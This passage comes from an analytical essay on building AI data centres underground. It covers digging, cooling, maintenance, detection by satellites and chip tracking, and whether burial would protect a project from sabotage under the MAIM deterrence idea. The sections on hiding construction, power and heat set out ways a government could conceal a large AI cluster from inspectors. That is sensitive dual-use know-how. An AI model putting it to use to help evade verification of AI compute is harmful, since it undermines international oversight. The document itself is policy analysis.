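Companies already run data centres underground, but on a smaller scale and mostly in space that somebody else dug. TeckNexus' *Underground AI Data Centers* gives the example of Iron Mountain's site in an old limestone mine in western Pennsylvania. In Norway, the Lefdal Mine Datacenter occupies a former olivine mine, and Green Mountain has a site in a former NATO ammunition store near Stavanger. Both use cold fjord water for cooling. Lefdal has advertised room for about 200 MW, enough for a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

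TeckNexus lists physical security and "thermal stability" among the advantages of building underground. A steady rock temperature may help a small site, but at 1 GW it makes almost no difference. The Norwegian mines are a useful precedent because they use fjord water for cooling. Area Development's *Peek a Boo Data Centers* (2025) says that AI's need for power is pushing data centres underground, but a buried site needs just as much electricity as one on the surface.

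Hydropower stations show that gigawatt-scale electrical equipment can work inside a mountain. Dinorwig in Wales can generate about 1.7 GW from a machine hall roughly 180 m long, 23 m wide and 51 m high. But nearly all of that energy leaves through the cables as electricity, so the station has very little heat to remove.

### Digging the halls

A 1 GW cluster needs about 10,000 racks at 100 kW each. The racks alone would cover about 5,000 square metres, the same as Fordow's whole floor area. They also need aisles, pipes and network equipment. If these bring the total to ten times the racks' own area, and the transformers, pumps and heat exchangers double that, the site needs about 100,000 square metres of floor. At a height of 10 m, that is a million cubic metres, or nearly five halls the size of Dinorwig's.

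This estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or more. Operators could leave much of the electrical equipment outside, for instance, or stack the racks on several floors.

Long, thin tunnels would also make the cluster's network harder to build. Fordow's gallery is 13 m wide, and a hall that wide with 100,000 square metres of floor would be almost 8 km long. Teague and colleagues note that copper cables between racks work up to about 3 m, and that the optical cables to the nearest switches reach roughly 50 m. Wide halls with several floors would suit the network better, and they are possible in good rock. At Gjøvik in Norway, builders dug an ice hockey arena about 60 m wide inside a mountain for the 1994 Winter Olympics.

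A crew blasting a tunnel 8 m high and 10 m wide might advance 40 m a week, a good but realistic pace in sound rock. It would remove about 160,000 cubic metres a year, so six crews working at once could finish the halls in a little over a year. They would first have to dig the access tunnels, and poor rock would slow them down. Two to four years seems a fair guess for all the digging. Iran dug heavily at Pickaxe Mountain for nearly four years, and Dinorwig took ten, although that project also included reservoirs and many kilometres of tunnel.

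Digging would be a small part of the cost. It would cost between $200 million and $1 billion, using a deliberately wide range of $200 to $1,000 per cubic metre. Epoch AI estimates the cost of construction and computing equipment at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at $32 billion. The site's developer plans to expand it to 1.2 GW. Even the high estimate for digging is about 3% of Epoch AI's figure.

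The delay would be more serious. Abilene takes around two years to build, and xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train the leading models has been growing about fivefold a year. If that continues, a cluster large enough for the biggest training run when digging starts would have only a twenty-fifth of the computing power needed two years later.

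A government could avoid some of this delay by digging halls before it knew which chips would go in them. The halls, pipes and power cables should last for decades. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so a 1 GW hall refitted with new chips after four years could do more than six times as much computing with the same power and cooling.

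### Repairs and replacement chips

AI clusters break down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 H100s would stop about every half hour. Many repairs need a person to unplug, clean or swap a part.

A cavern has a big advantage over the seabed because technicians could walk to the racks. Microsoft sank a capsule of 864 servers off Orkney in 2018, and fewer than 1% of them failed in two years, about an eighth of the usual rate on land. But nobody could repair the ones that failed, and the company ended the project in 2024. Teague and colleagues consider the need for hands-on maintenance the most severe obstacle to training a large model underwater.

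New chip generations arrive every 12 to 18 months, though operators don't have to replace their chips each time. If a 1 GW site replaced all 10,000 racks every four years, it would receive about seven new racks a day. One or two trucks could carry them, but the road tunnel would have to stay usable. Iran had much less need to bring new machines into Fordow, where it was still running IR-1 centrifuges more than a decade after installing them.

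### Splitting the cluster

A developer could divide the chips among several caverns, either under one mountain or far apart. Each cavern would need less cooling, although the total would stay the same.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes the simplest way to train a model across several sites. Each training step uses a large batch of data to calculate how to adjust the model's weights. Each site can process part of the batch, and the sites then combine their results before the weights are updated. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in roughly this way, and researchers have found ways for sites to exchange results less often.

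Scher and Thiergart consider 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites of 5,000. They think a government trying to break an agreement could easily afford this even if it made the training run cost 30% more. Each site would draw about 6 MW, and a water pipe 30 cm across could carry away its heat. A site that size would be much easier to put in a disused mine than a large cluster.

At 1 GW the same approach would need about 170 sites, each with its own staff, power supply and data links. Twenty sites of 50 MW would be more manageable, but each would use at least 50 times as much power as Fordow. More sites also mean more network links that can fail. Epoch AI expects companies to keep most large training runs in one place for the next couple of years, because single sites are growing fast enough. A government worried about air attack or inspectors might spread its training runs across several sites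 instead.

Splitting is easier for chips that answer users' questions, since separate copies of a model can run at separate sites without constantly exchanging data.

### Hiding the construction

A million cubic metres of solid rock becomes about 1.5 million once it is broken up. Piled 10 m high, it would cover 15 hectares, about 20 football pitches, and moving it would take more than 100,000 truckloads. This would be easy to spot in satellite images, as the tunnelling at Fordow and Pickaxe was.

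They might not show what the tunnels were for. Western agencies watched Fordow for years before they agreed that it was an enrichment plant. Teague and colleagues suggest that a government could disguise the construction of an underground data centre as mining or civil engineering, or use an existing mine. A cavern for 100,000 H100s would produce only about an eighth as much rubble, which would stand out much less at a working quarry.

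The workers are harder to disguise. Abilene had about 3,000 people on site in July 2025, from many organisations. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They also warn that these methods depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A smaller site needs fewer people, which also makes it easier to hide.

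### Hiding the power and the heat

A 1 GW cluster uses more electricity than San Diego, which averages about 800 MW. It would need large transmission lines or its own power station, and either would attract attention. Utility records would also show unusually steady demand, but a foreign government would need cooperation or spies to get them.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that a government could use reactors like those on American naval vessels, which produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. One or two might run 100,000 H100s, while 1 GW would take at least five or so. Reactors also release about two units of heat for every unit of electricity, so putting them inside the mountain would roughly triple the heat to remove.

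Cooling equipment usually reveals a large data centre. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that analysts can estimate a site's capacity by combining satellite images of this equipment with permits and hardware specifications. If a buried cluster had its chillers on the surface, outsiders could estimate its size this way, although they could never have used the method to count Fordow's centrifuges.

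Warm water can be much harder to spot, especially in the sea. Teague and colleagues calculated how fast a current must flow to limit surface warming to 0.3 degrees, which would be too small to distinguish from natural changes. Releasing 200 MW along a 100 m strip and mixing it through 10 m of water requires a current of 0.17 m a second, and most coastal currents are faster than that. Releasing 1 GW the same way requires 0.83 m a second, but spreading the outlets along 500 m would bring that back down to 0.17.

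A lake would be a bad place to release the heat. For 150 MW in calm water, the estimated temperature rise is about 0.7 degrees, or 2.4 degrees in summer, when only the top layer mixes. At 1 GW, those figures become roughly 4.5 and 16 degrees. Releasing warm water at the surface is also risky because it can spread far. Researchers used satellites to track warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 km, though that plant was about 5.9 GW and gave off far more heat than a 1 GW cluster would.

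Transformers and pumps also make noise. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply. Teague and colleagues thought a floating sensor might pick up an underwater cluster of 150 to 200 MW from 5 to 20 km away, but ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum. In a cavern, operators could put the machines on soft mounts to keep much of the vibration out of the rock. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) does not study such signals in detail, but it notes that concealment can suppress them.

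### How large a cluster could stay secret?

Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, if nobody tries to hide them. Their conclusion rests mainly on one image classifier, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. A 1 MW data centre has the same sort of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a 0.1 MW one fits in a 12 m container. Fordow's power use is similar to that of these small sites.

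We can infer little about buried clusters from the 10 MW figure, because the classifier was meant to detect ordinary data centres on the surface. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they thought the upper end would be difficult. They did not model a site inside a mountain.

In September 2026, Teague and colleagues judged that computing power would be easier to hide in underground data centres than in underwater ones, mainly because staff could maintain them and the builders would not need cable-laying ships or submarine yards. They thought ordinary-looking industrial buildings would be easier still. But they gave the comparison only a few sentences at the end of a study of underwater data centres, and did not calculate the heat or rubble from an underground site. Their test case was 100,000 H100s, which would draw far less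 than 1 GW, so the study offers little support for hiding a cluster of that size.

The chips may be the best clue to a hidden cluster. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips or the memory and packaging they need, so Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

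A million H100s would draw about 1.3 GW, so the chip count alone doesn't rule out a secret cluster of that size. But one owner would need nearly all the missing chips, and they are probably spread among many owners. Knowing who bought a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covered only about 15% of the chips, partly because it included only sites big and visible enough to check from public sources.

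## Would burial protect an AI project from a rival's attack?

Burial could protect an AI project's chips from conventional bombs, but it would do much less to keep the project running, because an attacker could hit the power and cooling equipment outside. Fear of nuclear retaliation and the large number of data centres would probably do more than burial to discourage an attack between the United States and China. Burial makes the most sense for a country that has only a few large sites and an enemy with heavy penetrating bombs.

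### Why MAIM needs vulnerable data centres

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It concerns superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. If only one state had it, that state might invent weapons that could overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and the rivals could not rely on a promise of restraint. They would also be in danger if the state lost control of its AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it succeeds, and they expect a state that foresees this to slow down.

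Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. This could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. They treat a recursion as a red line that would justify sabotage.

Sabotage would start small and become more severe if the project continued. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists steps China might take against an American project, a list drawn partly from the original paper. Burying the project would protect it against only some of these steps.

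| Attack | What burial would do |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack on a training run or data centre | nothing |
| Covert sabotage of cables, grid connections or buildings | protect the halls, but not the lines outside |
| Assassination of leading researchers | very little |
| Conventional missiles | protect the chips, but not the cooling and power equipment outside |
| Small nuclear weapons | little at Fordow's depth, if the weapon burrows a few metres first |
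| Nuclear explosions high above the country, to burn out electronics | shield the chips, but not the grid |

MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, in which the attacker threatens to make the project fail. The alternative is deterrence by punishment, in which the attacker threatens to hurt the other state in another way, such as by bombing targets unrelated to AI. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage would probably only delay a project. States would then have to threaten punishment as well, which is more likely to lead to a wider war.

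A cluster that survived bombing would weaken denial further. This is why MAIM's supporters want AI projects to stay vulnerable and advise states not to harden them in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

### Would a state simply dig?

The obvious objection is that a state determined to build superintelligence would protect its cluster. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, suggest that a military project could use hardened underground data centres or split its training among many sites. They add that concealing the sites might keep rivals from noticing the project.

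Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading data centres are so large and give off so much heat that states "cannot easily" put them underground. Burial would be hard in most mountains, but much less so beside a large river or the sea, which could carry away the heat. The digging would also cost only a few per cent of what the cluster does. Their better argument is that a state that spent two to four years digging, and put further effort into securing its networks and chip supplies, could fall behind a rival that put its chips in ordinary buildings.

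They also argue that if a state ignored requests for transparency and kept fortifying its project, others would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions and could justify stronger action. A defender of the MAIM paper, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, goes further and suggests that a country could threaten to attack a rival's large underground data centre during construction.

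A ban on burying clusters would give MAIM a red line that outsiders can see, which it badly lacks. AI abilities improve gradually, and even developers struggle to predict what their next model will do. Jason Ross Arnold's main criticism of MAIM, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, is that a rival's progress is hard to watch. A million cubic metres of excavated rock would be much easier to notice. The ban would also fit MIRI's approach, which is to set red lines well before advanced AI is developed, such as limits on making chips or on gathering them in data centres. But satellites could show the digging without showing its purpose, as they did for years at Fordow.

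Fordow also provides little evidence that digging invites an early attack. The United States, Britain and France exposed the plant more than two years before it enriched any uranium, yet nobody bombed it until 2025. Iran has been building openly at Pickaxe Mountain since 2020, and no source describes a heavy penetrating bomb hitting the tunnels. Early strikes do happen, as when Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it started operating, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons.

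Attacking a nuclear-armed state over a tunnel would be far riskier than bombing Fordow was. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. They think the risk of war would rise sharply if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. By then the tunnels might be finished, and a state that attacked earlier, while they were still empty, would have to act on much weaker evidence of danger.

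### Is a protected cluster more like a missile silo or a missile shield?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, recommends almost the opposite of MAIM. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while making such attacks harder by hiding, dispersing, defending and hardening AI infrastructure and building in spare capacity.

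He argues that peace during the Cold War depended on both sides having nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, so neither gained by attacking. Under MAIM, stability would instead depend on readiness to strike first. Each side would study the other's AI work with near-paranoia, and a mistaken report could start a war.

The comparison works well if superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects. A hardened cluster would then resemble a missile silo, which protects a country's ability to respond without taking away its rival's. If AI that improves itself could produce decisive superiority within months, the cluster would be closer to a shield against nuclear missiles. The rival would have good reason to fear it, and a promise not to attack would be hard to keep. The disagreement over hardening is therefore largely about how suddenly AI could shift the balance of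 power.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, had earlier questioned whether the threat of sabotage would work at all. They argued that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it attacked, so it might as well go ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful if it pushed a rival towards safer methods or made it spend resources on protection. In their view, then, the threat has some effect if a rival uses up resources burying its project, even if nobody ever attacks it.

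Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. He counts underground data centres only as a reason the United States might refuse to back down, but if burial worked, it would also make the six-month delay less likely. Lowering both of the later estimates to 45% would cut the total to about 14%.

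### What would strikes on computing power achieve?

A model from July 2026 estimates how long attacks on American or Chinese computing power would delay superintelligence. It starts with a forecast of the world's AI chips and each country's share of them. China has about 14% now, but the model uses 9% at the time of the attack, on the assumption that tighter controls will cut off some imports, smuggling and remote access. The model adds a forecast of software progress, then removes chips and calculates how much later the attacked country would reach a given level of AI.

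The attacker has several options in the model:

- It can destroy 50% to 90% of the country's existing computing power.
- It can destroy the factories that make and package advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan and China.
- It can do both at once.
- It can do both and then keep destroying 90% of the new computing power each month.

Destroying data centres alone causes little delay, because new chips soon replace the lost ones. Attacking chip factories can cause nearly ten times as much delay, but only if it happens early. By the time models are powerful enough to frighten a rival into attacking, the country has already installed most of the chips it needs. Attacking both stays effective for longer, and a continuing campaign works much better than any single attack. Still, no attack in the last year before superintelligence causes a delay of more than three years. Across the whole period, the model's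 author suggests assuming that strikes cause a delay of roughly one to five years.

The defender can recover much of the loss by pooling its surviving chips. In the model, the government gives 90% of them to the leading AI company, which stops serving customers and uses all its chips for research. Suppose that company had a fifth of the country's AI chips before the attack and, as in the model, used 37% of them to serve customers. That leaves 12.6% of the country's chips for its research. If the attack destroyed 90% of the country's chips, pooling would give research 9% of the original total, cutting its computing power by less than a third. If the attacker hit only the chip factories, pooling could leave the company with more chips than it had before.

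These results depend on the defender continuing to build at full speed. Private investors and insurers might refuse to fund or insure expensive new sites that could be attacked, and the government would then have to do so instead. On the other hand, to destroy the chips, an attacker would have to hit several dozen sites, some with more than one building, without starting a nuclear war. China would find this harder than the United States, because it would have more targets to hit and less ability to reach them. It would also damage its own chip supply by attacking factories in Taiwan.

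### How much would burial change the result?

The July model does not include burial or any other hardening. The user sets the share of chips an attack destroys, and the model doesn't calculate whether a weapon could reach them. Its author expects, though, that strikes would drive the surviving projects into hardened sites under military control.

A much simpler calculation shows roughly what burial could add. Suppose a country's stock of AI computing power doubles every year, and an attack leaves a share s of it working. If new chips keep arriving on schedule, the country is back to its old total after

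log₂(2 − s) years

If the attacker keeps destroying the same share of the new chips, the country instead stays behind its original schedule by

log₂(1 / s) years

The table assumes that the attacker destroys 90% of the chips above ground and none of the buried ones, and that the country keeps burying the same share of its new chips. It leaves out changes in software.

| Share buried | Share left working | Recovery time after one attack | Lag during a continuing campaign |
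|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 11 months | 40 months |
| 25% | 32.5% | 9 months | 19 months |
| 50% | 55% | 6 months | 10 months |

Burying a quarter of the chips makes little difference against a single attack, because the country would recover within a year anyway. Against a continuing campaign, it halves the delay. Burial is therefore most useful against an enemy that can keep attacking, but such an enemy is also best able to keep destroying the cooling equipment outside. If the enemy stopped every buried chip by destroying its cooling, but still stopped only 90% of the chips above ground, burial would lengthen the delay to about 45 months with a quarter of the chips underground and 52 months with half.

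Slow digging also makes it hard to keep a large share of a country's computing power underground. Suppose a country starts digging halls with enough electricity for a quarter of its current AI chips, while its total computing power doubles every year. Even filled with the latest chips, which improve about 1.6-fold per watt each year, the halls would hold only about 16% of the country's computing power after two years and 10% after four. That could still be enough for one protected project, especially if the government had already decided which company would use the halls.

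### An enemy that can hit back

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is weakest in the defender's ability to fight back. American bombers reached Fordow without facing any known fire, after Israel had spent nine days attacking Iran's air defences. Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to threaten the United States.

An attack on the American or Chinese mainland would be very different. Delaney notes that the United States could not tell whether a Chinese long-range missile was carrying a conventional or a nuclear warhead. American leaders might have to decide how to respond before it landed. Wildeford and Delaney also point out that the United States, in its 2018 nuclear policy, kept open the option of answering a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so even the lower steps of the escalation ladder carry some risk.

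The threat of retaliation favours the defender, but it protects a data centre in an open field just as well as one under a mountain. Burial matters more if leaders doubt that threat. Rendall and colleagues compare the situation with the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to prevent a dangerous shift in power. At least one analyst has urged Washington to consider bombing Chinese data centres if China gets close to human-level AI first.

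China would have more reason than the United States to bury its AI clusters. Only the United States has the MOP and a bomber that can deliver it, and China has fewer data centres to spread the risk across. A conventional missile warhead is lighter than the MOP, so even a very fast one would be unlikely to penetrate more than about 20 m of solid rock. American clusters under a mountain would therefore be safe from almost any conventional Chinese weapon, though their equipment outside would still be vulnerable.

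Countries without nuclear weapons are closer to Iran's position, since they would have to rely on allies, air defences or deep burial. Their attackers could also include states with little AI of their own. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

### One site or dozens

The United States dropped twelve MOPs on Fordow after studying it for more than 15 years. Doing the same to 30 buried clusters would take 360 bombs and 180 flights by B-2s, of which the United States has only about 20. An attacker would also need to know each cluster's weak points. This strongly favours a defender with many sites, and burying even some of them would multiply the attacker's work.

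But the defender gets most of this benefit by spreading out. Mazarr argues that without nuclear weapons neither power could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland, most of which are in ordinary buildings. The July model's estimate is lower, at several dozen targets, because the largest sites hold so much of the computing power. If AI companies keep building larger campuses, the number of important targets may not grow much.

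Concentrating computing power at one site would help an attacker even if the site were inside a mountain. A state that depended on one huge buried cluster would have the same weaknesses as Fordow, with a single known site and openings it could not do without.

### What the attacker can destroy

An attacker could not be sure that a strike on a cluster would destroy every copy of a model's weights, because the developer can copy them to many places beforehand. A model with two trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes and fits on one ordinary drive. Iran, by contrast, needed trucks to move its enriched uranium and now has to dig to get some of it back.

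This favours the defender, but it doesn't require burying anything under a mountain. A rival could also steal copies, and burial doesn't protect against hackers. Wildeford and Delaney think theft might keep China competitive, which would give it less reason to bomb the project. Without chips, though, the weights are as little use as enriched uranium without centrifuges. A small cluster could run the model for some purposes, but recursive self-improvement would need vast computing power.

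The strongest argument for burial is that chips would survive an attack better than centrifuges do. Chips have no rotors, so the shaking that probably ruined many of Fordow's machines would do them much less harm, though it could break pipes and connectors. A chip just shuts down if it loses power or cooling, whereas a power cut can wreck a centrifuge. Developers regularly save a training run's progress, so they could resume from the last saved copy. If the halls stayed intact, the owner could restart the cluster after replacing the damaged equipment outside.

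A long shutdown would hurt a buried AI cluster more than a buried stockpile of uranium, because uranium keeps its value in a sealed tunnel while chips lose theirs as better ones appear. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a cluster big enough for today's largest run would, after a year out of action, have only a fifth of the computing power that the largest run then needed. An attacker could keep the cluster shut down without reaching the chips, by hitting the cooling towers and pumps and then hitting them again whenever the owner rebuilt them.

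The value of burial depends on how long the project needs. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have recursive AI self-improvement taking months to years to produce superintelligence. An attack that stopped a cluster for six months could be decisive early in that period, but one near the end could come too late. The cluster's owner may need to keep the cooling running only for the critical months, perhaps with strong air defences around the cooling equipment.

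### Knowing whether it worked

More than 17 months after the strike on Fordow, the public doesn't know whether its halls collapsed. An attacker could more easily tell whether a large buried cluster had stopped, because it would no longer draw hundreds of megawatts of power or release that much heat. But the attacker would have difficulty ruling out a restart elsewhere. The owner might have copied the model to another cluster, and researchers could keep making progress with fewer chips.

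This uncertainty helps the defender before an attack, since Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state can't credibly threaten sabotage if it lacks confidence that the sabotage would work. It could endanger the defender after one, because an attacker that had already accepted the risk of war and couldn't tell whether it had succeeded might attack again or use a more powerful weapon. By the rough estimate made earlier for Fordow, a nuclear weapon of a few kilotons could collapse halls 80 to 90 m down.

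### Attacks on data centres in the 2026 war

Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf on 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel went to war with it. Drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another damaged a third site in Bahrain when it landed nearby, according to the company's statement in Fortune (2026). Amazon reported structural damage and loss of power. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, called this the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

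Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres, so that customers can keep working if one fails. This works well against a fire or a local power cut, but an enemy can hit several zones on the same day. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region, and Kahn (2026) describes disruption to banking and payments.

About a month later another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy. Iran then declared 18 large technology companies legitimate military targets.

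These attacks show that data centres are easy to damage. They are weaker evidence for MAIM, because Iran seems to have wanted to punish American companies and their host countries rather than stop anyone from building superintelligence. The strikes disrupted ordinary cloud services, and they hit sites in the Gulf, not on the American mainland. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars write in their Modern War Institute article that being in the United States or China gives a data centre some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks.

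Burying the data centres under a mountain would have been excessive against these drones. A thick concrete roof might have kept them away from the servers, and better air defences could have protected the power supply as well. Sites that might face drones need different protection from sites that might face MOPs, so the Gulf attacks support modest hardening at many data centres rather than deep burial at a few.

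### Defences proposed since the attacks

American proposals since then have focused on keeping AI services running and discouraging attacks. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (April 2026), Frelinger and Mueller argued for an AI sector that could absorb an attack and for defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Like Mazarr, they take the idea from the Cold War, when nuclear forces that could survive an attack made rivals less tempted to launch one. They don't present the strategy as a way to win the AI race.

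*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure. It proposes a detailed secret plan for officials and a vaguer public warning. Such a warning costs far less than digging and covers every site, but sanctions might not deter a state that feared for its survival. The commenter who defended MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article called a threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening", and thought it plausible but destabilising.

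The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in August that the AI sector be designated critical infrastructure, the label the US government gives to systems such as the power grid (ARI 2026). It also wants companies and officials to share more information about threats, and it wants more research into protecting the infrastructure. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* treats "continuity of compute" as a national security priority because government agencies increasingly depend on AI.

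*AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares data centres that train or run military AI with the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. It warns that an enemy could also act without weapons, for example by stirring up local opposition to a data centre or to the power and water projects it needs. A buried cluster would be at least as vulnerable to such opposition as one on the surface, because it would need the same electricity and also years of digging.
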